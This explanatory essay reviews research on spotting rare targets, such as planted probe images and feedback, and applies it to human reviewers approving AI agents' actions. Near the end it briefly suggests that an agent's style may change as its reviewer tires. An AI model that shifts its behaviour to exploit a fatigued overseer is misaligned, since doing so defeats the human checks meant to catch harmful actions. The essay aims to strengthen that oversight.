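Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of images with many targets and telling people how they had done. In the set-up Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 images, 2% of which had a target, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 images, half of which had one. They missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms.

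Two later studies found that bursts also made professional airport baggage screeners and laboratory specialists who look for cervical cancer better at telling targets from harmless items. But bursts add work (400 extra images for every 1,000 in the original experiment), and the benefit fades within a few dozen images.

Chen and Howe tried to make the benefit last by spreading the planted targets throughout the work. They had one person read each image instead of two and used the time saved to show images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People knew about the planted targets and got feedback on them. In the first of two experiments, they probably caught more real targets than pairs of readers did, but they also raised more false alarms and took longer to decide that an image was clear, averaging 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5. A second experiment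 with simulated tumours found no convincing gain in people's ability to tell targets from harmless shapes, so the researchers did not recommend a clinical trial.

Planted targets seem to have worked about as well as a second reader, though the study's standard was whether they worked better. That might be good enough for a company that can't afford two reviewers for every change. The company might also accept more false alarms if a miss would do much more harm than an interruption.

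Planted items have to resemble the real danger. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, people searched for two kinds of rare letter among many others, and planting one kind more often mainly helped them find that kind. In an older experiment described by Chen and Howe, frequent water bottles did not help people find a rare gun. Planted commands that delete files might therefore keep a programmer alert to deletion without helping them notice a leak of private data.

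Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output, as airports already plant images of threats in baggage scans. A reviewer who missed one could take a break or get more training. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its trial to measure attention, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether doing this regularly improves the review of agents.

Some other changes have had measured benefits, though mostly in a single experiment or in other kinds of work. Code reviewers did better when they were told to look for security problems, and people judged an agent's requests better when the display showed more. Mitchell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to think before accepting it, for example by recording their own answer first. Users tended to like those systems less, which gives companies a reason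 not to build them.

Much of the rest of their list is untested for agents, including regular practice without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and a rule that nobody should review work they would benefit from approving. They also propose two new warning signs: a reviewer stops asking for more information as the stakes rise, and an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that any measure can become a target. For example, someone whose employer tracks how long they spend on each approval can leave the prompt open for a minute without reading it.
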